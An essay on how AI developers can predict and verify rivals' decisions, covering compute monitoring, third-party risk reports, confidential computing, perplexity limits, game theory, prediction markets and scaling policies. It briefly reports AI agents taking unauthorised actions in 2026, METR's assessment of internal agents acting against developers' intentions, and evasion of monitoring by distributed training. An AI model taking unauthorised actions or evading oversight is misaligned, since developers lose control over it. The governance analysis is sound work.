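Data centres take a long time to build, so outsiders can often see new computing power coming before a developer can use it. It is much harder for them to see what the developer then does with the chips. Microsoft trained a large model, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days in August and September 2026. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported the run when the company announced it on 15 October. The run broke no promise, but a rival relying on the announcement would have learned of it at least seven weeks after it began and at least two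 weeks after it ended. A satellite picture of the data centre would have shown that Microsoft could train such a model, but not that it had decided to.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a monitor could check data centres for forbidden training. The monitor could first inspect the number and type of chips in each data centre and rule out those with too few or too weak chips for a large training run. For the rest, it would need evidence that no such run is under way. Switching the chips off would be conclusive but very expensive, since they also serve customers. The monitor would therefore have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training while the chips are running, which an outsider can't reliably do from a power reading.

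Developers may also learn to avoid this kind of monitoring by spreading a training run over many smaller sites. Both papers warn that progress in distributed training weakens methods that look for large clusters. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip should remain more effective, because neither depends on the size of the site.

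A rival's computing power is mostly evidence of what the rival can do. A developer worried about a secret project can use it to put an upper limit on what the rival could achieve in the next few months.

### What developers do with unreleased models

Rivals can test a released model on the day it comes out. If a developer uses a model only internally, rivals depend on reports from the developer or from someone it has given access.

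METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot for such reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable models they were using internally, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. Because METR assessed all four companies in the same exercise and over the same period, they are easier to compare than when each publishes its own report. But the assessment covered only 16 February to 16 March, so if a developer had greatly expanded its internal use on 17 March, METR would not have examined the expansion in this way until the next exercise.

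Developers have better evidence than they publish. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and on a survey of how staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report only summarises this evidence, and that METR saw some of it through other work with the company. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out.

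The public reports cover the danger from a model, while a rival mostly wants to know how much the model speeds up its owner's work. A company could truthfully report that its internal agents are well behaved without revealing that they do half its research. A monthly figure for the share of research done by unreleased models might be more useful to a rival than a long annual study of their behaviour, provided that someone independent checked how the company calculated it.

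### Inspecting without exposing secrets

Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It instead shows this material to evaluators such as METR, who then publish their conclusions. A rival that trusts METR can rely on those conclusions without seeing the data. METR also works with OpenAI, so in principle it could confirm that both companies were keeping to a limit without telling either how close the other was to it.

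Hardware could take over part of this trust. In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a sealed part of its memory that even the owner of the machine can't read. Two developers could use it like this:

1. They agree on a program that answers one question, such as whether a training record shows a run above a certain size.
2. A feeds its encrypted records into the sealed memory, and the program runs on them.
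3. The chip signs a statement that identifies the exact program it ran, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. B checks the signature and receives the answer. It never sees the records.

This gives B something close to the readable programs of the second section, since B knows that the program text it agreed to is what ran. But the chip can only confirm which program ran. If A feeds in false records, or leaves out a run on machines elsewhere, the signed answer will be wrong. Confidential computing therefore works best together with a count of the chips, so that A can't keep an undeclared set. B also has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way to break the seal.

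A fixed program can check numbers, but it can't easily judge whether a company's internal debates suggest that it is about to abandon a pause, and an AI system might be able to. Both developers could agree on a model and let it read A's confidential documents inside sealed hardware. They would let it give only a short answer to a question fixed beforehand, then erase what it had read. This would keep it from carrying A's secrets to B, as a human inspector could by later taking a job there.

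Nobody seems to have tried this between competitors. The nearest case is Anthropic having its own model, Claude, review its risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by stating the model's conflict of interest. The review called the section largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an incident entirely when it could have described it more abstractly. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

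The review also showed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the company's stated level of risk. A competitor could not have learned this by counting chips. It may be the most useful detail in the review for forecasting Anthropic's choices, because it suggests that a similar decision could go the other way next time.

Claude was not a neutral inspector, since Anthropic built it and chose what it read. AI inspectors can also be unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the AI agents the researchers used for analysis often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident, according to Mother Jones. In the false-alarm calculation, such an inspector could have a high f as well as a low w. An inspector that reads documents may also be given ones written to mislead it.

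### A shared measure of progress

If two developers agree to slow down and let evaluators in, they still have to agree on what to measure. A limit on computing power becomes looser over time because researchers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of chips. Limits based on tests of ability have a different problem, because models soon reach the top score.

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed using a much older measure. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. Log-perplexity measures how badly the resulting model predicts text that it didn't see in training. If the model gave the token that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on over N tokens, then

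log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

For example, a model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 would score (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to this score. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) explains perplexity as a number of candidates, so a model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely possibilities has a perplexity of 10.

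Pachocki released figures for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. The probabilities below follow from his figures if he used natural logarithms, as is usual. Each is the geometric average of the probabilities a model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model that produced new results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
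| The range in which Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki associates each of these small differences with a large change in what models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models below 0.8 brought major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. He admits that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

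Pachocki therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree on a first limit that no model may pass until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set a new limit and a new milestone. He thinks this is urgent because AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up. Altman backed the proposal, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

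An agreed limit on the score would help rivals predict each other's choices. A score alone shows only how capable a model is, and OpenAI accepted the risk of showing competitors where it stands when it published its scores. With an agreed limit, the score is also evidence of what a developer decided. A developer can measure log-perplexity at any point during pretraining, so it can't plausibly claim to have crossed the limit without noticing, and an evaluator could report the crossing before the run ends. But if developer B stays on the safe side of the limit, at 0.72, developer A can't tell whether B is holding back or is stuck.

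The main difficulty is comparing one company's score with another's. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which its rivals don't have. A company that trains on more code will probably do better on such a test, even if its model is no better at anything else. Companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens under one tokenizer and a model scores 0.76 per token. If another company's tokenizer cuts the same text into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well will score 0.84. The developers could correct for this by dividing by characters instead of tokens, but they would still need a common text that none of them had trained on.

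HeadTopics reports that Microsoft has already made one comparison, in which its base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and licenses its technology, so the two could probably arrange such a comparison more easily than OpenAI and Anthropic could. Confidential computing might help companies that trust each other less. Anthropic's model could run on OpenAI's code in sealed memory and release a single number, without OpenAI seeing the model or Anthropic seeing the code.

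Even a perfect comparison of perplexity would leave out what happens after pretraining. Developers then train models by reinforcement learning and let them reason at length before they answer. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning drastically increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, estimates that the measure misses at least half the picture. He notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. Developers bound only by a perplexity limit could keep racing in the later stages of training, while rivals who monitored only perplexity would think they were holding back.

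Even OpenAI's own trend is open to question. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but acknowledges that there was little test data. Also, no model can reach a score of zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability. If he is right, limits set at equal steps in the score would allow ever larger jumps in ability.

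These objections apply to using perplexity alone, which Pachocki doesn't propose. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around. It would work better alongside a limit on reinforcement learning and a report on internal use, with evaluators who could check all three.

### What a reliable forecast requires

Suppose that A and B agree not to train a model below 0.70 until they have better monitoring, and A wants to predict whether B will stop there. A first needs to see what B is doing. An evaluator inside B can follow the run that B has declared, and a count of B's chips shows how large an undeclared run could be. A needs both checks, because the evaluator could miss an undeclared run and the chip count doesn't show how far the declared run has gone.

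B's way of deciding also has to be stable, or at least change slowly enough for A to respond first. Evaluators would therefore have to report changes to B's rules for lifting the limit, as well as what happens in training.

The agreement also depends on a common measure, since a model that gets 0.70 on B's own code may be much weaker or stronger than one that gets 0.70 on A's. If each developer uses its own test, either can sincerely but wrongly accuse the other of a breach.

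The evidence must also arrive in time. A 38-day training run, like Microsoft's, could begin and end between two quarterly reports. If evaluators reported every week, A would learn of the run with about a month of training left.

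## Why forecasts of rivals' choices go wrong

Weekly reports from an evaluator inside developer B would show developer A what B is doing now. A would still have to guess what B will do next month, while B makes the same guess about A. Some forecasts fail because the rival reacts to them, and even accurate forecasts sometimes do harm.

### Launches that answer other launches

Suppose developers A and B both plan to launch a model on the same day. Launching first is worth 10 to either of them, and each day of testing given up subtracts 1. If A expects B to keep to the date, A gains by launching a day early. B can foresee this and gains by launching two days early. This reasoning continues until the launch is ten days early, when the lost testing cancels out the value of going first. By then neither developer has gained anything, and every forecast of the original date was wrong. These figures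 leave out any harm to people outside the two companies that the skipped tests would have prevented.

In the best-documented case, Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, postponing several projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), he promised in a memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in the company's own tests. Techyes carried a report that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date up to the 9th because of pressure from competitors. OpenAI released the model on the 11th, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

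OpenAI disputed part of this. Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, said that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came that week (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had been building the model for many months and outside testers had used it for several weeks, which would mean that it existed before the code red. That is good evidence that GPT-5.2 itself was not a reply to Google, but weaker evidence about the date, since a company can finish a model for its own reasons and still hurry the launch. The claim that the date moved comes from an unnamed source and the denial comes from an interested party, so it is most likely that OpenAI changed the date modestly under pressure. Simo also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, and none of these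 reports describes a test that OpenAI skipped.

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, as the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) noted. Accounts of why differ. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Unveils Powerful GPT-5.3 Codex Minutes After Anthropic’s Own Launch* says that both companies had reportedly planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. OODA Loop, a trade news site, says OpenAI timed its announcement to match Anthropic's. One company was probably reacting to the other, but they were competing for publicity. Both models were already finished, so changing a launch time by 15 minutes made no difference to safety.

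Two launches close together are weak evidence that one company was reacting to the other. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, a week after a launch by Anthropic (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). If three rivals each release a notable model about every 60 days, at times unrelated to OpenAI's plans, there is a 31% chance that at least one of them has launched in the seven days before any given OpenAI release. The chance of a launch on the same day is about 5%, so a same-day launch is better evidence of a link, though it doesn't show which company was following the other. Showing that a company reacted requires knowing what date it had planned before its rival moved. Of these three cases, only the code red comes with that kind of evidence.

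### Restraint that a rival can take for granted

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, if A knows that B will hold back no matter what A does, A races and gets 5 instead of 3. B gets 0, when it would have got 1 by racing too. A's forecast was accurate, but B's was wrong if it expected A to hold back too.

If A thinks B might find out in time and race too, the earlier calculation for translucent players applies, and A should hold back only if it puts the chance of that above 50%. So B has to convince A both that it wants to hold back and that it would race if A did, even though these two claims are in tension.

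B's fear of a catastrophe can make it hard for A to believe that B will race if A does. With the payoffs above, B does better to race once A has raced, because racing gives it 1 and restraint gives it 0. But suppose B thinks a race would be worse than losing, and so values joint racing at −2. B will then stay restrained even after A has raced, and A can predict this from what B's executives say publicly about the danger. The developers most worried about racing are the easiest to exploit in this way. They would need a different response to a breach, one they don't dread themselves, such as ending joint safety work.

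None of this is a problem if A sees the game as a stag hunt, because A then has no reason to race once it knows that B will hold back whatever A does. But B often won't know which of the two games A thinks it is playing, and A has a strong incentive to claim it is the stag hunt.

Suppose B has to choose between always restraining and always racing, and A can see which it chose. If B always races, A races in either game and B gets 1. If B always restrains, B gets 3 if A is in the stag hunt and 0 if A is in the prisoner's dilemma. Restraining is therefore better for B if it thinks the stag hunt is more than one-third likely, so a company that holds back on principle may be making a reasonable bet. But a conditional rule that A can read and believes would give B 3 in either game.

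### When someone else ends up deciding

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

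A rival that had studied OpenAI's governing documents would have known that the directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but not that staff and an investor could reverse the decision in less than a week. The directors hadn't publicly accused Altman of moving too fast, so this was not clearly a dispute about safety that the more cautious side lost. But anyone who had been relying on that board to stop a dangerous project would have had to redo their forecast.

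Even an ordinary turnover of leaders wears a forecast down. Suppose A thinks that B's present leaders would hold back a dangerous model with probability 0.9, and that whoever replaced them would do so with probability 0.4. If B has a 3% chance each month of changing leaders, A should put the chance of restraint at 86% for a decision three months away, 75% for one a year away and 64% for one two years away. If A's payoffs require 80% confidence, A can rely on B for a season but not for a year. (The same leaders may also rewrite their safety policy, which has much the same effect.)

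Investors can change a company's decision even when the same people are in charge. Fortune reported that at the time of the code red, OpenAI was burning through cash, counting on raising another $100 billion, and in need of growing subscription revenue to satisfy its investors. A company in that position may sincerely intend to pause and then find that it can't afford to. Dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers had also left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Rivals that hire such people learn how their old employer made decisions, but it may decide differently after they leave.

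A rival can't safely assume that a developer will behave the same way after a stock-market listing as it did before. The listing would probably give rivals more information about the developer, since listed companies in the United States have to report the departure of a director or chief executive within days and publish accounts every quarter. But it might also make the developer less willing to delay a launch, because shareholders and staff paid in shares could see the price fall the same day.

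A developer may fail to foresee what its own AI systems will do, as happened in 2026 when agents took unauthorised actions. A rival's forecast of the developer's decisions won't cover actions the developer never decided on.

### Several rivals at once

The calculations so far have involved one rival. Suppose A has five rivals, and each will show restraint with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the probability is 0.8, that chance is only 33%.

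In the stag hunt, suppose A gets 4 if everyone restrains and 0 if it restrains while any rival races. If A races, it gets 3 when all its rivals restrain and 1 otherwise. A should then restrain if the chance that all its rivals restrain is above 50%, as in the game with two players. If A is 80% confident in each rival, that chance is 51% with three rivals and 41% with four, so A should restrain in the first case and race in the second, even though each rival is equally trustworthy in both. With five rivals, A needs to be 87% sure of each to restrain.

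Developers' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same research and respond to the same investors and governments. A simple way to include this is to suppose that with probability c all five follow a common influence and do the same thing, and that otherwise each decides separately. Each still restrains with probability p overall, and c is then the correlation between any two of them. The chance that all restrain is cp + (1 − c)p⁵:

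| Chance that each rival restrains | No correlation | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 82% | 86% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 33% | 45% | 56% | 80% |

So correlation helps, up to the point where five rivals are as predictable as one, but it also makes it more likely that all five will race. With p at 0.9, the chance of that is one in 100,000 with no correlation and about 5% at a correlation of 0.5. Correlation also means that a single breach should make A much less confident in the other rivals. After one rival races, A's estimate for each of the others should stay at 90% if they decide separately, but fall to 45% at a correlation of 0.5.

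Rivals' choices can also be negatively correlated. The more companies hold back, the more customers there may be for one that doesn't, so each may be tempted to race just when it expects the others to hold back. In the extreme case, no two rivals ever race at the same time. The chance that all five hold back is then 50% if each does so with probability 0.9, and zero if each does so with probability 0.8.

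An agreement that can survive one defector is far easier to rely on. If the five decide independently, the chance that at least four restrain is 92% when each restrains with probability 0.9, and 74% when that probability is 0.8. Whether A can safely ignore the fifth depends on which firm it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm's progress creates danger, so a laggard that keeps racing does no harm until it catches up.

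### Races to commit first

Developers who all want joint restraint can still fail to achieve it because they disagree about the terms. Suppose a deal would give two developers 6 units of value to divide, and each gets 1 if they race. Any division that leaves both with more than 1 is better for both. But if each has publicly insisted on 4, the demands add up to 8, and they race. In practice, they might disagree about how to share a joint limit on computing power, or whether the limit takes effect before or after one of them finishes its current model.

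Each side then has a reason to fix its demand before the other does. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses this danger under the name "commitment races", which comes from a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo. Clifton is mainly concerned with powerful AI systems but includes the people who oversee them. His example is Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Here "yield" means accepting the other side's terms:

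| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A insists** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A is sure that B will insist, A should yield, since −1 is better than −10. So a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, wins the game. But both drivers may do this at once. Suppose A expects B to commit unless A commits first, and if A hurries to commit, there is a probability s that B commits at the same time. Waiting gives A −1. Hurrying gives A 1 if only A commits and −10 if both do, for an average of 1 − 11s. A therefore does better to hurry as long as s is below 2/11, about 18%, even though a crash is ten times as bad for A as backing down.

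Being good at prediction can be a handicap, because if B knows that A will foresee B's commitment and adjust to it, B can commit safely. B has less to gain from committing if A is known to be slow or inattentive, since A might not notice in time. Clifton makes the same point about transparency, that in a game of Chicken a driver has less reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it go. He also gives the opposite case, in which a country that watches another closely catches it building a doomsday device and can object before it is finished. The difference seems to be timing, in that transparency helps prevent conflict when it reveals a commitment still in preparation, but rewards whoever made the commitment if it is already irrevocable.

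One remedy is to limit the commitments anyone can make. Clifton notes that the law doesn't usually let people who make threats ask in public to be jailed if they fail to carry them out. Developers could similarly agree not to bind themselves to terms before a set date.

Developers could also replace the contest with a lottery, an idea that Clifton takes from the political scientist Robert Powell's work on war. Suppose only one of two developers can have something worth 10, such as permission to train the one very large model that an agreement allows. If they raced for it, A would have a 60% chance of winning and each would lose 3, so A could expect 3 and B could expect 1. A lottery with the same odds is worth 6 to A and 4 to B. But the developers have to agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the race, each expects 4 from racing and should still accept an even lottery,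 which is worth 5. If each underestimates the other so much that it puts its own chance at 90%, each expects 6 from racing, and no lottery can offer both of them that much. A lottery also doesn't force the loser to honor the result.

A lottery would also work for the earlier dispute over 6 units. If the two sides had agreed beforehand to choose between their proposals by coin toss if they clashed, each could have expected 3 units instead of 1. Each side's average would still have been 3 even if both had demanded 5 and offered the other 1.

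Clifton also mentions surrogate goals, a proposal by Tobias Baumann. An AI system would come to care about something harmless as much as about what matters to it, so that extortionists would threaten the harmless thing instead. Carrying out the threat would then do no real damage. This might suit an AI system whose designers can choose its goals, but it is hard to see how a company could get its investors to care about a surrogate goal. The proposal also deals only with threats, which are just part of the problem.

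### What prediction markets add

Some people bet on what AI companies will do. On Polymarket, the largest site for such bets, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens by a deadline, so a price of 58 cents implies a probability of 58%. In late March 2026, traders gave GPT-5.5 a 58% chance of release by the end of April and an 89% chance by the end of June, according to PredictMarketCap. OpenAI released it on 23 April. That was a fair forecast a month ahead, but it is only one case.

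The evidence about other events is much better. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, analysed all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket up to September 2026. They looked at 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, and counted an event as predicted if the price of its main contract was at least 50 cents. One day before each event was first reported, traders had predicted 56% of those that already had a contract trading. They had predicted all 51 central-bank decisions in another set, whose dates are known in advance.

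Diplomatic talks were easy to predict, while military strikes and ceasefires were hard. The day before the event, the median price was 97 cents for talks and 32 cents for strikes and ceasefires. Of these events, a ceasefire is the most like an agreement between AI companies, since each side stops because the other does. Traders usually didn't expect a ceasefire even the day before.

Traders were also much better at judging whether something would happen than when. Fan and colleagues compared contracts that set different deadlines for the same event and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. For 42 events where prices implied a date, the date implied one day before the event was still a median of 18 days too late. They also used the full set of deadlines to warn of events in the coming week. When they set the threshold to catch half of those events,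 about three in four warnings were false, so a developer that moved up its own launch after every warning would usually have done so unnecessarily.

Forecasters can have high accuracy overall and still miss the events that happen. Of Polymarket's settled Yes/No contracts, 74% ended in No, so someone who always bets No is usually right. A developer worried about a rival needs to know how often forecasters predicted the events that did happen.

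Only insiders know the planned date of a model launch, and some have apparently traded on it. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that it would release a model by 13 December, and four of them together made over $13,000, The Information reported. Thirteen new accounts staked $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser (Ground News, *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*). In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. In its report of the case, Wired counted 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, many of them tied to release dates (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). Some suspicious trades concerned Altman's removal in 2023 (VCPost, *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading*,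 2026). Most of this is suspicion based on betting patterns. The one well-known prosecution from an AI company, of a Google engineer accused of making $1.2 million, concerned data on popular searches (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*).

In principle, insiders should make prices more accurate, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that betting sites have courted them for that reason. The evidence that they do is mixed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, cites a finding that about 3% of Polymarket accounts are responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. Yet Fan and colleagues could not improve a forecast of events in the next three days by adding what skilled, large or new accounts had bought in the previous 24 hours. These results are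 compatible if prices already reflect what such traders know. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found larger forecasting errors in markets with more of the one-sided trading that economists take as a sign of inside information. It found smaller errors in niche markets with wide gaps between buying and selling prices, which it attributes to specialists. Contracts on AI models may resemble these niche markets, but none of these studies tested them separately.

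An outsider can't easily tell a leak from a rumour by watching a prediction market's price. Nechepurenko tried to measure how much of each price move came before the news. Of 12,708 markets where inside information seemed plausible, he could calculate the measure for 88, and it held up for only 12 when he shifted the assumed time of the news. Prices are also cheap to distort. PredictMarketCap's figures for late March 2026 show about $84,000 of trading in a contract on whether Google would release Gemini 3.5 by the end of May. A company that wanted a rival to expect a launch, or not to expect one, could afford to move a market of that size.

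Even when traders are honest and well informed, a prediction market's price covers only part of what a rival wants to know. Under the contract rules given in Accrue's *What day will OpenAI next release a new frontier model?*, a model counts only once the general public can use it, so closed tests and private access are excluded. A developer could train a model and use it for its own research for months while the contract stayed at No. A No also doesn't show that the developer is holding back, since the model may not be ready.

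When insiders move a price, they seem to do so a few days or hours before the launch. That is far too late to help a rival decide whether to pause a training run for three months, but early enough for a rival with a finished model to launch first.

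## Pledges that developers can make themselves

Insiders who bet on a launch date reveal it a few days ahead at best. A developer can give its rivals much longer notice by telling them what it will do and binding itself to do it. Such a commitment is unilateral if the developer can make it alone, and multilateral if other parties have to consent before it takes effect. It is unconditional if the developer must act the same way whatever happens, and conditional if the action depends on what others do or on some event. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) combines these distinctions into four types. It adds that a commitment can penalize an action or remove the option, as when an invading general burns his boats so that his army can't retreat.

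### Why the pledge has to depend on the rival

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, suppose developer A can bind itself before developer B chooses. B's payoffs are then:

| A's pledge | B's payoff if it restrains | B's payoff if it races | B's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain whatever B does | 3 | 5 | Race |
| Race whatever B does | 0 | 1 | Race |
| Restrain if B restrains, race if B races | 3 | 1 | Restrain |

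In a prisoner's dilemma, only a conditional pledge by A makes restraint B's best reply. If A promises restraint whatever B does, B gets R by showing restraint and the higher payoff T by racing. If A promises restraint only on the condition that B shows it too, B still gets R by showing restraint but gets the lower payoff P by racing, because A then races as well. In the stag hunt, an unconditional pledge is enough, because once A is bound, B gets 4 by showing restraint and 3 by racing.

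A multilateral contract can require both developers to show restraint, because neither has to sign unless the other does. Each gets 3 under the contract and 1 without it. The contract can also be conditional, for example by requiring both to stop training if either one's model fails a specified test.

Dafoe and colleagues think unilateral conditional commitments are much harder to make than unconditional ones, probably because they require binding oneself to more complicated behaviour. A also has to notice B's choice and respond in time. If B can race for a share x of the contest before A reacts, B gets 5 for that share and 1 for the rest. Its average is 1 + 4x, which is less than 3 only if x is below one half.

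Several unilateral conditional pledges can together form a multilateral one. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise. No state has to go first and bear the disadvantage alone.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

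Most written pledges from frontier developers are threshold policies. In these, the company names a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and says what safeguards it will have in place before its models reach it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund).

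Anthropic originally wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advance faster than safeguards, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Taken at face value, this pledge depends on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, not on what anyone else does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that believed the pledge would expect Anthropic to stop at some point and would race to take the lead.

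The rival would have had trouble predicting when that point would come. Anthropic (2026) concedes that the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

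Automated research raised the same problem. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have brought expensive safeguards or even a pause. A rival should therefore have expected Anthropic to declare crossings late.

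### Competitor clauses

These policies also included exceptions, and Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's changed. At first, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

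OpenAI and Google also added competitor clauses. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said, more vaguely, that Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. Both companies revise these documents, so a rival needs to check the current wording before relying on it.

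A competitor clause, which is a pledge to keep safeguards unless a rival drops its own, may look like a loophole, but it is also the type of conditional pledge that can work in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it deters a rival depends on how much the rival would lose. Suppose B's payoff from racing falls from 5 to y when A invokes its clause. B will hold back only if y is below 3, so A's response has to cancel more than half of what B would gain from racing alone rather than alongside A. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival that dropped its safeguards, which is good for safety but limits how much its response can reduce that rival's payoff.

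A rival can predict much less from Google's clause, since it specifies neither a trigger nor a limit. Such clauses also create a danger when several companies have them. The companies could all keep their safeguards, or all drop them because the others have, and both outcomes would be consistent with the clauses. A false report that one company had relaxed its safeguards could then lead the others to relax theirs.

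### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts its precautions only because the team behind would otherwise overtake it. If the only team behind were sure to stop, the leader could take every precaution and still win. The promise also rewards caution, since OpenAI would help only a project it considered safety-conscious. But a company that expected its main competitor to stop for whoever got close first would have more reason to hurry at the start.

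OpenAI's promise works only if the leading developer believes it, and OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a project qualified. Its executives would have to judge that a competitor was both nearly finished and trustworthy, and then let it finish first. Neither Anthropic nor Google could safely plan on that. OpenAI isn't known to have invoked the clause.

### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own commitments are fairly modest and include keeping its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. The industry recommendations include security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model.

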